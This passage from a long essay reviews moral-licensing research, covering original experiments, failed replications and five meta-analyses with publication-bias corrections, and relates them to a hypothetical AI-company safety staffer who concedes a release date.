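In all of these studies, participants gain the licence by accident. Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012), in *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, asked whether people seek a licence when they expect to need one. In an early version of this work, described in the 2010 review, participants saw two job applicants, one White and one Black, and knew they would have to choose between them 24 hours later. Before choosing, they read about five incidents that might have been racist, such as a police officer stopping a Black man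 who matched a suspect's description. Participants called more of the incidents racist when the White applicant was better qualified. They seem to have been establishing that they cared about racism before turning the Black applicant down.

The published paper has two experiments of this kind. In a third experiment, participants who expected to take a test that might reveal racial bias gave a Black applicant exaggerated praise. A follow-up study found that a chance to establish such credentials made people more favourable towards a White person relative to a Black one.

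This complicates the story about Ruth, because expecting to concede could have caused her to seek the win. Suppose she knew in February that she would have to accept the October date. She might have fought hard in March partly to feel, and appear, serious about safety when October came. An observer would still see a win followed by a concession, but preventing the win would not have prevented the concession.

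The participants who turned down the Black applicant were choosing the better-qualified candidate. People who seek a credential beforehand may therefore only be afraid that a defensible decision will look bad, rather than planning something wrong.

### When a good deed might bind

The usual explanation for the foot-in-the-door results is self-perception theory, which Bem set out in 1972. Ferguson and colleagues derive two conditions for consistency from it. The good deed should take effort, because people learn little about themselves from an effortless one, and the later choice should be in the same domain as the deed.

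Gneezy, Imas and colleagues (2012), in *Paying to Be Nice*, used a laboratory experiment and a large field experiment to test whether the effect of a good deed depends on the effort it took. They argue that people who do a costly good deed see it as a sign that they are generous and then act accordingly, whereas a free one gives them no such sign, so they may slacken afterwards. According to Heger's *Altruism begets altruism*, participants in the experiment who were randomly assigned to make a costly donation were more likely to behave honestly later.

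This would help explain why licensing appears after tasks as minor as writing a flattering story or choosing the best job applicant. Ruth spent a month arguing with people who could damage her career, so if Gneezy and colleagues are right, her March win should make her less willing to compromise in October.

People's goals may matter as well. In an experiment by Fishbach and Dhar, students who thought of their studying as a sign of commitment to doing well then studied more, while those who thought of it as progress turned to other things, such as seeing friends. Susewind and Hoelzl (2014) found that the same distinction affects whether licensing occurs after moral behaviour. Telling people what they are like may encourage them to see their actions as a sign of commitment. In a 1975 study, children whose teachers repeatedly told them they were tidy dropped less litter than children who were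 told they ought to be tidy.

Actual commitment may have a similar effect. Effron, Cameron and Monin gave Democrats a chance to endorse either Barack Obama or John Kerry, then asked them to divide money between an organisation serving a White community and one serving a Black community. Among participants who scored higher on a measure of prejudice, those who had endorsed Obama gave more to the White organisation. Among lower scorers, endorsing Obama seemed to shift money towards the Black organisation, though the evidence for this was marginal. The people most dedicated to the cause were therefore the least likely to treat their endorsement as a licence to favour the White organisation. If this pattern held in general, it would be reassuring about safety staff.

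In *When virtue leads to villainy*, Effron and Conway (2015) tried to explain these conditions with one idea. They suggest that licensing is most likely when a good deed shows people that they are *not immoral* without suggesting that morality is central to who they are. When a deed brings people's moral identity to mind, they act consistently with it. A deed does this, they argue, when it requires a large sacrifice rather than a small one, when people focus on values rather than concrete behaviour, or when they feel a sense of commitment rather than progress. It does not when people are too mentally tired to reflect on it.

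### Whether the theory can fail

Each of these conditions is reasonable, but together they make it easy to explain any result after the fact. If people behave worse after a good deed, a researcher can say that the deed required little sacrifice or felt like progress. If they behave better, the deed required a larger sacrifice or reminded them of their values. If their behaviour doesn't change, the later act may have been too blatantly wrong. Effron himself cautions in Nautilus' *Why doing good makes it easier to be bad* that the theory cannot predict whether a particular good action will lead to bad behaviour.

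Researchers also disagree about when licensing occurs. Sachdeva and colleagues conclude from their story-writing task that affirming a moral identity leads people to feel licensed, while Effron and Conway conclude that a salient moral identity prevents licensing. Yet writing a story about how fair and kind you are seems to bring your moral identity to mind about as directly as any task could. Aquino and others used the same task in 2009 and found that it made people behave better. Studies of recalled good deeds conflict too. In Young, Chakroff and Tom (2012), people who recalled good deeds gave more to charity than those who recalled bad deeds or recent conversations, but in an experiment by Jordan, Mullen and Murnighan, recalling a good deed lowered people's intentions to help.

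Researchers also disagree about how the effort a good deed takes affects licensing. Sachdeva suggests in National Geographic's *Our moral thermostat* that licensing fades as good deeds become routine and take less effort. This implies that demanding deeds should license more, as expected if moral credit works like a bank balance. Gneezy and colleagues expect demanding deeds to license less. Results on privacy also conflict. Ferguson and colleagues cite one study that found licensing only when both acts were public and another that found it only when the later act was private.

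Some conditions, such as how ambiguous an act is, are hard to assess. Blanken and colleagues declined to rate the ambiguity of the acts in their 2015 review because it would have taken too much subjective judgement. Ferguson and colleagues agreed and used a rough substitute, treating failing to do good as ambiguous and doing harm as blatant. Other reviewers have since tried to rate ambiguity directly. But if experts have trouble deciding whether an act is ambiguous, a researcher can too easily explain away a disappointing result by deciding that the act wasn't ambiguous.

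The individual accounts are stronger than the theory as a whole because they make predictions that could turn out to be false. If good deeds earn moral credit, that credit should run out. If they serve as credentials, they should change what people think of the later act, and green shopping should not excuse theft. If deeds that require sacrifice commit people to behaving well, increasing the sacrifice required by a randomly assigned deed should improve later behaviour. No result could disprove the looser claim that good deeds license bad ones only in some circumstances, if researchers identify those circumstances afterwards. Ferguson and colleagues set out each theory's predictions before comparing them with the pooled evidence, and concluded that no current theory readily explains the pattern they found.

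## Attempts to repeat the experiments

The number of participants largely determines how much a repeated experiment can settle. A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

With n people in each of two groups, luck alone makes the gap between the group averages vary by about √(2/n) standard deviations from one study to the next. A gap has to be 1.96 times that large to be statistically significant. For 80% of studies to reach that point, the true effect in standard deviations, d, has to be about 2.8 times √(2/n), so each group needs 15.7/d² people.

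| True effect (d) | Where the figure comes from | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | Men who rejected sexist statements, 2001 | 21 |
| 0.62 | Flattering stories and donations, 2009 | 41 |
| 0.31 | Average in the 2015 review | 163 |
| 0.15 | Large repeat of the 2001 study | about 700 |

The original experiments were too small to reliably detect anything but a very large effect. The first row compares 30 men with 26. The story-writing groups had 14 to 17 people each, and the green-shopping experiment had about 45 students per shop. If the true effect was 0.31, these three comparisons would have detected it roughly one time in five, one time in eight and three times in ten, respectively.

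Small samples also limit what a failed repeat can prove. A study with 50 people per group can cast doubt on an effect of 0.87, but it would usually miss a real effect of 0.15.

### Flattering stories

Blanken and colleagues published the first direct replications of the story-writing experiments in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*. They translated the original questionnaire into Dutch. In the first study, 105 students in the Netherlands did the writing task and then said how much they would give to charity. In the second, another 150 did the task and then decided how long to run the imaginary factory's pollution filters. Neither study found a reliable difference between the groups.

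The third study was the online one with 940 Americans, in which people made amends but showed no licensing, either in their donations or in their answers about the filters. The procedure differed a little from the original. Participants believed the study was about writing style rather than handwriting, which would have made no sense online, and they donated from a bonus they might win instead of from their own money.

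Blanken and colleagues planned the two student studies to have 95% power to detect the original effects, but that calculation seems to cover the difference among all three groups. The test of licensing compares only the flattering and neutral groups, which had about 35 people each in the first study and 49 in the second. If the true effect was 0.31, the first study had roughly a one in four chance of detecting it, and the second roughly one in three. The online study, with more than 300 people in each group, would almost certainly have detected an effect of 0.31, but had only about an even chance of detecting 0.15.

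In each study, between 44% and 56% of participants did the writing task incorrectly, either writing about somebody else or using the words to say what they were not. Most of them were outside the group given flattering words, which is the group that matters for licensing. In the student studies, 28 of the 35 people given flattering words in one and 42 of the 49 in the other wrote about their own good traits as asked. These people still did not differ reliably from the neutral group.

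Combining the three new studies with the two originals gave an average of d = 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.35. The best guess is close to zero, but the interval includes the 0.31 from the 2015 review.

### Sexist statements

The best result for licensing comes from Ebersole and colleagues, who repeated the study in which students marked sexist statements right or wrong and then judged the cement job. Most of the 3,134 participants in this experiment were students at 20 universities and colleges in the United States and Canada, and the rest were recruited online. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether results change over a semester, so participants did the task on a computer, among several unrelated experiments in random order.

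People who had judged statements about "most" women favoured a man for the job slightly more than people who had judged statements about "some" women (4.44 against 4.31 on the seven-point scale, the d of 0.15 in the table). With so many people, this gap is very unlikely to be luck, but it was so small that only about three of the 21 samples showed it reliably on their own. None showed a reliable effect in the opposite direction.

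Comparing 0.15 with the original 0.87 overstates how much the effect shrank, because the 0.87 was for men only. Among all the original students, the gap between the same two groups was 0.5 points. If the women's answers were about as spread out as the men's, that is a d of roughly 0.6, so the effect in the repeat was about a quarter as large. Men and women in the repeat reacted to the statements almost identically, which suggests that the original sex difference was a fluke and that the women's supposed feeling of insult needs no explanation.

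Ebersole and colleagues had planned to test that sex difference, and they added a test of the overall effect only after seeing the combined results. This is less suspicious than it normally would be, because Monin and Miller had originally predicted the overall effect and had not expected the sexes to differ.

The replication also included a question about whether women are as able as men to do any kind of job. The statements had no reliable effect on the answers. That fits the idea that a credential makes people more willing to voice an awkward opinion about one job without changing what they think of women.

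A more serious problem is that the replication left out the control group, which saw no statements. The gap of 0.13 points could come from people in the "some" group making amends for the statements they had accepted, from licensing in the other group, or from both. So the largest successful replication in this literature cannot show that a good deed made anyone behave worse than they otherwise would have.

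### The star applicant

Xiao and colleagues repeated Study 2, in which participants chose the best of several job applicants, and included a neutral group. Their study was a registered report, which means that reviewers decided whether to accept the plan before any data existed. *Revisiting moral licensing* (Chambers, 2023), the editor's account of that process, records three rounds of review. The planned sample gave a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25.

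After exclusions, 932 Americans took part online. On the police job question, choosing a Black star applicant made almost no difference (d = 0.02 to 0.08, depending on which participants the analysis included). On the cement job question, participants who had chosen a woman favoured a man less than the control group did (d = −0.38 to −0.50). This is moral consistency, the opposite of licensing, and the effect is larger than the average licensing effect in the 2015 review.

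Xiao and colleagues also added two tests. To see whether a credential works less well outside its own domain, they gave the police question to some people who had chosen a woman and the cement question to some who had chosen a Black applicant. They also used a questionnaire to measure how much people worry about what others think of them. Someone with a credential should have less to fear from others' opinions, so this worry should affect their answers less. The study found no evidence of either effect.

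These two results provide little evidence for or against the theory. Choosing the star did not consistently produce licensing even within the same domain, so the experiment could not properly test whether changing the domain weakens the effect. Reviewer Marek Vranka had also warned that the sample was probably too small for the added tests. Another reviewer, Ethan Meyers, pointed out that both tasks were about hiring, so participants might not have seen sexism and racism as separate domains.

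The team also had to answer Meyers's larger complaint, that Study 2 contains neither a clearly moral act nor a clearly immoral one. Chambers did not accept fame alone as a reason to repeat a study. He asked the team to rebut the criticism, add a study without the flaw, or admit the flaw and explain why the repeat was still worthwhile. In the next round, Meyers added that credentials are supposed to work by changing how people interpret a doubtful act, but that the 2001 experiment had not measured this.

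The team therefore asked participants what they thought of the choices. According to *Reply to PCIRR Stage 2 decision letter #726*, participants saw choosing the Black star applicant as moral and passing him over as a sign of racism. They thought having no preference between men and women was the least prejudiced answer. So the choices seem to have the meanings the theory requires, at least when people are asked to think about them. But people who simply pick the applicant with the best grades may never think that they have done something admirable.

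If so, either the original 2001 result was a false positive, or the task worked then and has since stopped working. The second possibility fits the finding that participants in the repeat were more likely to choose the star when that person was Black or a woman than when he was a White man. The original study found no significant difference of this kind. Some of the recent participants may have chosen the star partly *because* of race or sex, which is more controversial than choosing the best applicant regardless of either.

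Vranka suggested an explanation for the reversed effect on the cement question. Participants were much more certain that race doesn't affect how well someone can do a job than that sex doesn't. Choosing a Black star applicant may therefore have seemed unremarkable, while choosing a woman may have made people think of positive discrimination and led them to insist afterwards that gender should not matter. Xiao and colleagues found this plausible but had no data to test it.

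The two large repeats used the same cement question but got opposite results. They used different good deeds and comparison groups, and were about nine years apart. The comparison group may well be the main reason the results differed, because only Xiao and colleagues compared people who had a credential with people who had done something neutral.

### Green shopping and recalled good deeds

Later experiments have also failed to reproduce the finding that buying green products leads people to lie and steal. *Green consumption does not make people cheat* (Urban, Bahník and Braun Kohlová, 2019) reports one close replication and two looser ones, with 1,274 participants in total, none of which found licensing. Each experiment varied how much green consumption people engaged in, then gave them a chance to cheat for money on a different established test of dishonesty.

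The failure to find the effect again is a problem for moral credit in particular, because the original result was one of the clearest signs that people use credit to offset acts they know to be wrong. The new experiments had, on average, more than four times as many people as the original. They also used three cheating tests, so it is less likely that a badly chosen test hid the effect.

One possible reply is that moral credit earned by shopping does not extend to something as different as theft. *No Evidence of Within-Domain Moral Licensing in the Environmental Domain* (2021) reports a test that avoids this objection, because both steps concerned the environment. The researchers repeated a recent study online with 1,765 people, and registered their methods and analysis before collecting the data. Recalling their own environmentally friendly actions did not make people less supportive afterwards.

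In *Failure to replicate moral licensing and moral cleansing in an online experiment*, Rotella and Barclay (2020) predicted that people who generally prefer to cooperate would license themselves less after a good deed and make more amends after a bad one. They found neither licensing nor amends, and no difference between cooperative people and others. Their checks suggested that the first task had worked as intended, so they concluded that effects like these probably do not arise online.

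### A random sample of the literature

People who repeat a famous experiment may pick one they already doubt. To avoid this, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues chose the studies for *Moral Licensing* at random. They presented the results in a talk in October 2024, but no paper seems to have followed.

The team started from 224 articles connected with two well-known reviews of licensing. They kept experiments that were designed to produce licensing and could be run online, which left about 110 studies from 53 papers. Twenty-two students in a doctoral seminar on open science at the University of California, Berkeley, ran the replications. Each took a randomly assigned paper, asked its authors for any materials that were not public, and recruited 2.5 times as many people as the original study. A second student checked the survey and the analysis, and the team committed to its methods in advance.

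The team excluded one of the 22 studies from the main results because the meaning of its materials had changed over the years. Some of the others tested a prediction that licensing would occur under one condition but not another. The team counted each of these as two findings, which made 25 findings in all.

| Result | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 18 (73%) | 2 (8%) |
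| Consistency | 1 (4%) | 5 (20%) |
| No reliable effect | 6 (24%) | 18 (72%) |

The percentages come from the talk, and the counts are the whole numbers that fit them best (18 of 25 is actually 72%). The 8% overstates the support for licensing, because one of the two licensing results was only marginally significant. If licensing did not exist, about one of 25 tests should still be significant by chance, in either direction.

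The clear success was a 2020 study by Berger and others, in which people reported their income less honestly after earning it on a platform with a social purpose. The marginal success, by Greene and Low, also concerned dishonesty. But the three failures with green shopping were about cheating too, so these two results don't establish that licensing is real for cheating.

The five consistency results are harder to attribute to chance. They came from studies of charitable giving and environmental behaviour, including two by Rotella and Barclay. Donnelly and colleagues correctly conclude that they found more evidence for consistency than for licensing, but the counts imply that only one of the 18 original licensing findings reversed. Of the other four consistency results, three came from studies that had originally found no effect and one from a study that had found consistency before.

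The replications found smaller effects than the originals in 80% of cases, but 16 of the 25 (64%) found effects in the same direction. If the true effects were all zero, about half should have done so, and chance alone would produce 16 or more about one time in nine. A weak effect in the original direction is therefore possible, and a replication with 2.5 times the sample of a small original study could easily miss it. For example, if the original had 40 people per group, the replication would have 100 per group and would detect an effect of 0.15 less than one time in five.

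Moral licensing could still be real if its effects are very small, but the original studies would then have been unlikely to detect it. Donnelly and colleagues calculated that if the replications measured the true effects, a typical original study had only an 11% chance of detecting the effect it tested. About one in nine of the original studies should then have found licensing, but nearly three quarters reported it. The most likely reasons are that studies that found no licensing went unpublished, or that researchers tried several analyses and reported the one that worked.

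The audit tested everything that researchers have called licensing, including studies that differ greatly from Ruth's situation. In one, Christians prayed before deciding whether to donate. In another, researchers told people that lottery money came from either a state agency or a casino. Some studies measured nothing worse than buying a luxury. A defender could fairly say that failures like these do not count against the core idea. But other studies were close to that idea, such as those in which people hypothetically hired a Black applicant or recalled helping someone, and the audit's two licensing results make a reliable core effect unlikely.

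### How other findings fare

Failed replications are common throughout psychology, so the audit's figures are easier to interpret alongside a general replication rate. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They found a significant effect in the original direction for 151 claims, or 55%. Some papers supplied several claims, so they also calculated a rate that counts each paper equally. That rate was 49%, both overall and for the 58 psychology papers.

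This 55% can't be fairly compared with the audit's 8%, because Tyner and colleagues repeated only positive results, while six of the audit's 25 findings were originally null. Of the 19 that originally found licensing or consistency, two replicated, or three counting the marginal one. That is 11% to 16%, still far below half, and a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 19 findings.

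Smaller samples in the audit probably do not explain the gap. Repeats in the general project typically had a better than 99% chance of detecting the effect reported in the original study. Donnelly and colleagues put that chance at 59% for a typical original licensing study, and a sample 2.5 times as large raises it to about 93%. If the original studies had estimated the size of their effects accurately, most of those effects should have reappeared.

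In other ways licensing looks much like the rest of social science. The typical effect in the general project shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10, or from a d of about 0.5 to 0.2. Roughly 9% of the claims showed a significant effect in the opposite direction, so one reversal among 18 licensing findings is not unusual. Tyner and colleagues also warn that the replication rate depends on how success is defined. The 13 definitions they tried gave rates from 29% to 75%.

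### Online participants and dated materials

Defenders of licensing can reply that many of these repeats took place in the wrong setting. If a good deed works by protecting a person's reputation, it should have little effect on somebody alone at a screen, with nobody to impress. Rotella and Barclay explained their own failure this way, and *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* supports the idea with a pooled comparison of watched and unwatched participants. Every repeat in the audit was online, as was the new version of the star-applicant study.

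The reply has some force, but it doesn't explain all the results. Blanken and colleagues ran their first two studies in a laboratory and found no licensing there either, though those studies were small and the students worked at separate desks or in cubicles. People online also react to what they have just done. In the larger story-writing study they made amends, and after choosing a woman for the consulting job they became less inclined to favour a man for the next one. A defender of licensing has to explain why these reactions still occur online when licensing doesn't. Concern for reputation might explain the difference, but licensing would then depend mostly on what other people will tolerate, and less on a person's own conscience than Monin and Miller believed.

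Materials can also go out of date. Tyner and colleagues ask whether someone repeating a 2009 study that used President Obama should use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. This matters for licensing because one of the tasks in the audit had people endorse Obama before making a hiring decision. Endorsing him may have felt more like proof of an open mind in 2008 than it does now. Donnelly and colleagues accept that statements about race from 2011 may also read differently a decade later.

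This argument is weaker for the story-writing task, because words such as "kind" and "fair" can hardly have lost their meaning in the five years between the original and the repeat. Even where the argument is plausible, it makes licensing hard to predict. If choosing a star applicant licensed Princeton students around 2001 but has the opposite effect on Americans today, nobody can say in advance whether delaying a release would license an engineer at an AI company.

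A better test would be large and have an experimenter in the room, a neutral comparison group and a good deed that people today recognise as good. None of the repeats of the prejudice and story-writing experiments had all of these. Donnelly and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers establish one licensing effect that appears reliably before they study when it grows, shrinks or reverses.

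## What the meta-analyses found

Most licensing experiments were too small to establish much on their own, but together they involve tens of thousands of people. A meta-analysis combines studies into one average, giving more weight to larger studies because chance affects their results less. Since 2015, five teams have published meta-analyses of moral licensing. Their averages range from 0.32 to slightly below zero, although they drew on many of the same experiments. The meta-analyses differ mainly in which studies they included and how they adjusted for unpublished ones.

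### Two early averages of about 0.3

Blanken and colleagues pooled 91 comparisons with 7,397 people, an average of about 81 per comparison. The average effect was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.38, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain it. But results varied a lot between studies, and the team attributed about 55% of that variation to real differences rather than chance. Taken at face value, their figures imply that the true effect could range from about −0.2 in some experiments to 0.8 in others.

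They looked for what might explain these differences. It made no reliable difference whether people thought about good deeds or good traits, whether the later behaviour was real or hypothetical, or whether both acts belonged to the same domain. The only factor that mattered was whether a comparison had been published. The 57 published comparisons averaged 0.43, so the 34 unpublished ones must have averaged only about 0.1.

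In *Moral licensing: a culture-moderated meta-analysis*, Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch (2017) found almost the same average, 0.32, from 106 effects. They also reported licensing in North America and Western Europe but consistency in South-East Asia. The evidence for South-East Asia was very weak. It rested on five results, and a later reanalysis found that they all came from one group of participants.

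Both teams included only tests in which the original researchers had expected licensing. For example, Conway and Peetz predicted in one study that people would license themselves after recalling a recent good deed but not a distant one, so Blanken and colleagues counted only the people who recalled a recent deed. They made two exceptions to this rule.

Counting only the results for which a paper predicted licensing can create an effect where none exists. Suppose good deeds change nothing, and a researcher tests two situations. By chance, people behave slightly worse after the good deed in one and slightly better in the other. The researcher then writes a paper sincerely explaining why licensing should occur only in the first. A meta-analyst using this rule counts the first result and drops the second, so the average shows a licensing effect.

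The rule also excludes studies by researchers who weren't looking for licensing. The 91 comparisons include all three of Sachdeva's story-writing experiments, with effect sizes of 0.60, 1.10 and 0.57, but not the 2009 experiment in which Aquino and others used the same writing task and found that people behaved better.

It seems best to read 0.31 as the average result among researchers who expected licensing, which may be well above the average effect of a good deed. The rule can be defended on the grounds that licensing may only happen in certain situations, so including studies of other situations would dilute the effect. But this defence assumes that researchers knew beforehand where licensing would occur, and neither the theories nor the first meta-analysis had reliably identified any such situations.

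### Correcting for missing studies

Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, first compared the two datasets and found several mistakes. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch had entered the green-shopping experiment on cheating twice, with effects of 3.2 and 3.5 instead of about 0.5. The original paper had labelled standard errors as standard deviations, which made the spread of scores look far too small and the effect far too large. Blanken and colleagues had counted a study by Young and others as evidence of licensing, although people in it gave more after recalling good deeds. Both teams had also reversed the direction of the results in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*.

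Kuper and Bott corrected these errors and merged results that came from the same participants or shared a control group. That left 76 independent effects with an average of 0.27. They then used two methods to estimate what the average would be if every study had been available.

The first method, PET-PEESE, uses the sizes of the studies. It works in three steps.

1. For each study, calculate the standard error, which measures how far luck could have moved the result. With two equal groups and N people in total, it is about 2/√N, so it is large for small studies.
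2. Plot each study's effect against its standard error and fit a straight line. If no results are missing, small studies should scatter more widely than large ones but have the same average, so the line should be flat. If small studies tend to appear only when they find something big, the line slopes upwards.
3. Follow the line back to a standard error of zero. This gives the result to expect from an enormous study, where luck plays no part.

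For licensing, the line was −0.05 + 1.36 × the standard error. It predicts an effect of about 0.38 in a study with 40 people, 0.22 with 100 people and 0.04 with 1,000. The corrected estimate is the starting point of the line, −0.05, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.16. (When the starting point clearly differs from zero, researchers refit the line using the square of the standard error, which is more accurate for real effects. That wasn't necessary here.)

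The second method, a selection model, uses statistical significance instead. It assumes that journals, or researchers deciding what to submit, favour significant results. The model has three unknowns: the average effect, how much the true effect varies between studies, and how likely a non-significant result is to be published compared with a significant one. A computer finds the combination that best fits the published results. If non-significant results turn out to be a third as likely to be published, each published one represents about three that researchers obtained, and the estimated average effect falls.

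This method gave a corrected effect of 0.18, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.29. Allowing for missing results improved the model's fit slightly, but not significantly (p = 0.065). So one method suggests that the effect is entirely due to missing studies, while the other suggests that about two thirds of it is real.

Some of this disagreement may be due to chance, since the two intervals overlap from 0.06 to 0.16. But for the 40 North American effects, the two methods gave estimates of −0.13 and 0.31 with intervals that did not overlap, so at least one method must be wrong there.

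PET-PEESE gives too low an estimate if small studies find bigger effects for a reason other than bias. For instance, researchers might have recruited more people when they expected a weaker effect. Kuper and Bott doubt this, because nobody knew what made licensing stronger or weaker. But simulations show that the method can underestimate a real effect, especially when researchers have tried several analyses and reported the best one.

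The selection model overestimates the effect if its p-value threshold is in the wrong place. Licensing researchers have sometimes treated a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10 as support for their prediction. The model counts these results as published failures, so it overestimates how easily failures get published. When Kuper and Bott moved the threshold, the estimate dropped to about 0.05 or lower and the model fitted the data much better. They tried this only after seeing the two methods disagree, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test, but the explanation is plausible.

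PET-PEESE also has one well-known success, on "ego depletion", the idea that self-control runs down with use. A meta-analysis of almost 200 studies had put the effect at 0.62. PET-PEESE suggested that the true effect was about zero, and two large replication projects later found no effect.

Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch had argued that missing studies could not be a serious problem, because it would take 4,531 unpublished null results to make their average effect non-significant. Kuper and Bott point out that this calculation assumes the effects in the missing studies average zero. If the true effect is zero and the studies with positive results get published, the unpublished ones will average below zero, and it would take far fewer of them to make the overall average non-significant.

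Kuper and Bott conclude that the average effect is very small and that even 0.18 may be too high. They don't claim that the average effect is exactly zero, and their figures can't establish that it is.

### Letting in the foot-in-the-door studies

Ferguson and colleagues dropped the rule about predictions and included any experiment with a suitable design, whatever the researchers had expected to find. Their 217 effects, from 31,242 people, averaged 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10.

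They warn against reading much into that figure, because it mixes two kinds of research that usually find opposite results. One is the foot-in-the-door experiment, which researchers have used since the 1960s. The experimenter first asks for something so small that most people agree, such as wearing a badge for a good cause or giving directions, and then asks for something larger, such as volunteering or donating. The control group gets only the larger request. Ferguson and colleagues included these experiments only if both requests were for something morally good, which ruled out requests to take part in market research.

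The 37 foot-in-the-door effects averaged −0.44, a fairly strong tendency towards consistency. The 176 effects from other research averaged 0.11 towards licensing (interval 0.05 to 0.17). This second average is about a third of the early estimates, before any correction for missing studies.

The effect also depended on the later behaviour. In the 67 effects where people could do something bad, such as cheat, the average was 0.25. (The paper gives the upper end of the interval as 0.44 in some places and 0.34 in another, but 0.34 fits the other figures, so the interval is probably 0.16 to 0.34.) Where people could only do less good, such as give less to charity, the average was 0.03, excluding the foot-in-the-door research. So a good deed seemed to make people a little more willing to do wrong but no less willing to help.

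"Something bad" covers a wide range here, including saying that a man would suit the cement job better, which could be a practical judgement. Ferguson and colleagues later sorted these 67 effects and found that 21 involved behaviour with a plausible innocent explanation and 36 did not. They lacked the information to classify the other ten.

Correcting for publication bias then reduced the effect for bad acts from 0.25 to −0.04 with PET-PEESE (interval −0.26 to 0.18) and to 0.004 with the selection model. The two methods agree here, unlike in the earlier reanalysis. Ferguson and colleagues advise against treating corrected figures as the true effect, and say only that it is probably smaller than 0.25. Their caution about the exact number is sensible, but publication bias could still account for all of their best evidence for licensing.

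The foot-in-the-door result held up better. PET-PEESE showed no sign of bias, and the selection model moved the estimate only from −0.44 to −0.47. Still, none of the unpublished studies the team collected were foot-in-the-door studies. Failed experiments from the 1970s are hard to trace, so the consistency effect may also be overestimated.

Ferguson and colleagues also used their data to test the theories. According to the moral credit account, fear of hypocrisy should prevent licensing when the later act is plainly wrong and in the same domain as the good deed. Under their first classification of the acts, licensing appeared in those studies (average effect 0.25) but not where the theory predicted it (−0.03). When they reclassified the acts by whether people had a plausible excuse, both averages were close to zero, though the first was now based on only five effects. The predictions of the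 moral credential account failed under both classifications.

### Imagined and real good deeds

Another comparison in the same review seems encouraging for insiders. The average effect was 0.17 after hypothetical good deeds, which included writing a flattering story and imagining oneself volunteering. It was about zero after recalled deeds and −0.16 after deeds that people actually performed. Someone could easily conclude that people feel licensed by good deeds they only imagine but committed to behaving well by those they perform. On this reading, Ruth's win should have made her stricter, because it was real.

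But foot-in-the-door experiments always use real deeds, and they supply about half of the 75 effects in the "performed" group. If the 37 foot-in-the-door effects average −0.44 and all 75 average −0.16, the other 38 must average about +0.1. This rough calculation gives every study the same weight, but it suggests that the negative average comes from the foot-in-the-door studies.

Ferguson and colleagues checked this more carefully by putting several features of the studies into one model. After they accounted for the type of research, the gap between performed and hypothetical deeds was no longer significant (−0.13, interval −0.31 to 0.05). The most recent meta-analysis, *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, focused on licensing research. Before correcting for missing studies, it found nearly identical averages for performed (0.26) and imagined deeds (0.24).

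So it is still unclear whether real deeds in general make people more consistent. The foot-in-the-door effect looks fairly solid, but its cause is less certain. People who agree to the small request may come to see themselves as helpful, or they may just find it awkward to refuse the larger one. These explanations have opposite implications for Ruth, because her manager is also asking her to agree to something.

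### The 2025 analysis and its correction

Amanda Rotella and Pat Barclay, whose own online replication had failed, conducted this most recent meta-analysis with two colleagues. It covers 155 effects from 115 experiments with 21,770 people. Like the early reviews, it leaves out conditions in which the theory predicted no licensing, so it probably shares some of their bias.

The average effect was 0.21, or 0.15 when Rotella and colleagues kept only studies with a neutral control group. The 88 published effects averaged 0.26, while the 67 unpublished ones, which involved almost 6,500 people, averaged 0.02. A gap this large is hard to explain unless researchers or journals have been holding back results that show no licensing, although the unpublished studies could also be of lower quality.

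To correct for this, the team averaged the results of 36 models instead of choosing between PET-PEESE and a selection model. The models differ in whether they include an effect, whether that effect varies between studies, and what kind of publication bias they include, if any. Models that fit the data better got more weight. The corrected average was −0.08, very slightly in the direction of consistency.

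The method also produces a Bayes factor, which here measures how many times as likely the data are if there is an effect as if there is none. A value of 9 would favor an effect, 0.11 (about one ninth) would favor no effect equally strongly, and a value near 1 would favor neither by much.

The paper reports two different overall effects, neither of which supports licensing in general. Its text gives an effect of −0.08 with a Bayes factor of 1.37, which is weak evidence for an effect in the direction of consistency. Its summary table gives −0.02 and 0.46, which is weak evidence against any effect.

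The table below sets the five analyses side by side, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Analysis | Studies pooled | Average before correction | After correction for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanken and colleagues, 2015 | 91 comparisons, 7,397 people | 0.31 (0.23 to 0.38) | See 2019 |
| Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch, 2017 | 106 effects | 0.32 (0.23 to 0.41) | See 2019 |
| Kuper and Bott, 2019 | 76 independent effects from the 2017 data | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.35) | −0.05 (−0.26 to 0.16) or 0.18 (0.06 to 0.29), depending on method |
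| Ferguson and colleagues, 2024 | 217 effects, 31,242 people | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) overall; 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) without foot-in-the-door; 0.25 for bad acts | −0.04 or 0.004 for bad acts |
| Rotella and colleagues, 2025 | 155 effects, 21,770 people | 0.21 (0.12 to 0.29) | −0.08 (−0.12 to 0.00) overall; 0.51 (0.00 to 0.79) when explicitly observed |

The five meta-analyses are not independent. Kuper and Bott reanalysed data that Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch had collected, and Rotella and colleagues took many of their studies from the earlier reviews. If the original experiments share a flaw, it affects all five analyses. All the teams except Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch found signs that publication bias had inflated the evidence for licensing, and only one of the corrected overall averages is clearly above zero.

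### Being watched

The exception in the last row of the table is the main finding of the 2025 paper. Rotella and colleagues compared watched and unwatched participants to find out whether licensing depends on people's reputation with others or on their self-image. This matters for insiders because most of the people who see Ruth's concession in October also saw her win in March.

Two coders sorted the studies into three levels of observation. Participants alone in a room or online counted as unobserved, and those in a shared laboratory or classroom counted as partly observed. Participants counted as explicitly observed if they answered the experimenter directly or knew somebody would see their responses. The coders could classify 119 of the 155 effects.

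| Level of observation | Effects | People | People per effect | Average before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 15,313 | 219 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
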